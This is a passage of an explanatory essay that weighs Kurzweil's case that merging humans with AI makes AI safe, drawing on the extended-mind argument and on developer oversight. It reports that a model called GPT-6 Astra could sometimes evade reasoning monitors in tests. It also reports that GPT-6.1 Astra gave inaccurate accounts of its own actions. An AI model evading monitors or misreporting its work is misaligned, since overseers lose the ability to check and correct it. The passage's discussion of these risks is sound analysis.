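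A faster connection doesn't determine the AI's goals. It might improve supervision by letting a person notice mistakes sooner and correct them more often. But the person would probably still make decisions far too slowly to check everything a team of AI agents does. A connection that writes to the brain would also give a badly behaved AI a new way to influence its user.

Current implants are a long way from testing any of this. Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received a device that lets him move a cursor, although Vance writes in *The Merge* that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

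### Has the merger already begun?

Kurzweil's best reply is that the merger doesn't have to wait for implants. In *the Playboy interview* (Hochman, 2016), he said of his phone's connection to the cloud, "It is part of who I am." The following year, in a talk published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he called such devices "brain extenders." He expected them to move inside the body eventually, but considered the difference between inside and outside arbitrary. If he is right, people were merging with AI before it reached human level, and it is no longer a problem if human-level AI arrives before implants.

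The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had argued for a similar view in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, so he looks the address up. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They concluded that if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, Otto believed it before he looked it up, and part of his mind is in the notebook.

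In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because it meets four conditions, though they were unsure whether the last one is necessary. They did not think every handy object qualifies.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| It is a constant part of his life | He takes it everywhere | True for heavy users, until the company changes or withdraws the model |
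| He can get the information easily | He turns to the page | It answers in seconds |
| He trusts the information automatically | He does | Some users do, although it makes mistakes |
| He accepted the information in the past | He wrote it down himself | Usually not, because the chatbot composes a new answer |

A chatbot can therefore come close to counting as part of a heavy user's mind, especially if it stores the user's notes. The comparison with Otto's notebook doesn't cover an agent that plans and acts for its user, because the notebook makes no decisions.

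Clark and Chalmers also suggested that one person's beliefs could be partly held by another person, such as a secretary or an accountant. This matters more for Kurzweil's argument than the notebook does, because an accountant who keeps track of a client's money may be part of the client's extended mind but can still steal from the client. So even if an AI system is part of someone's mind in this sense, it can have goals that person doesn't share.

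### Who can see and change the goals

Users have little power over an AI system's goals. They can give it instructions, switch to a competitor or stop using it, but the developer decides how to train it and when to replace it. The developer also sees far more of what it does. OpenAI says it monitors the full record of actions and written reasoning during internal use of GPT-6 Astra, the model before the one it shelved, and that the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

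Even OpenAI has a limited view of its model's reasoning. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found in tests that the model followed safety restrictions more often than its predecessor, but its reasoning was harder to monitor. The model had more control over what appeared in that reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors in tests designed to challenge them.

People can't inspect their own neurons either, and they often misunderstand their own motives, as a defender of the extended mind could object. But people have lived with human motives for a very long time and have laws, customs and institutions for dealing with them. The company that supplies an AI system can also retrain it overnight, which no company can do to a person's brain. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra are a particular problem for the comparison, because a user who gets an inaccurate account of what the system has done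 can't correct it.

Kurzweil also argues that AI comes from human culture, which doesn't depend on implants. Language models make this argument more convincing than it was in 2005. He had expected engineers to copy the brain's methods, but a learning method could serve almost any goal. Human writing is full of what people value, so a model trained on it learns a great deal about fairness, kindness and keeping promises.

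An AI that learns about human values from text also learns about fraud and revenge, and knowing what people value is different from acting on it. A confidence trickster, for example, has to understand other people's values very well. Developers also train their models further, and may accidentally reward behaviour that nobody wants. Kurzweil seems to accept that good values won't appear automatically. In the interview summarised by TWiT, he said that "we must train AI to mirror human reasoning".

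### What survives on each side

Kurzweil is right that AI isn't an alien invader, since people build it, train it on human writing and decide how to use it. Better laws and institutions can therefore make it safer, and his 2024 article calls improving them the most important approach to AI safety. This position is sensible, but it doesn't depend on brain implants.

Even if developers make superhuman AI safe, people may no longer be able to follow or contribute to the most important decisions. A good connection to AI could help them take part. That would be a strong reason to want merger, but it assumes that the AI already has acceptable goals.

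The critics have the better argument about what must come first, but their evidence doesn't show that AI that stays separate from humans has to be dangerous. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra through its own tests, and GPT-6 Astra respected restrictions more often than the model before it. These results suggest that developers can detect and reduce some kinds of bad behaviour without connecting AI to human brains.

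Kurzweil and Hibbard disagreed in 2005 about how far such work could go. Kurzweil thought no purely technical strategy would be enough, because a greater intelligence would always find a way around a lesser one's safeguards. Hibbard answered that developers should design AI that doesn't *want* to get around them. Kurzweil's view is the more worrying one for his own timetable. If he is right, then between the arrival of superhuman AI and the merger, people would have to rely on that AI having learned good values from them.
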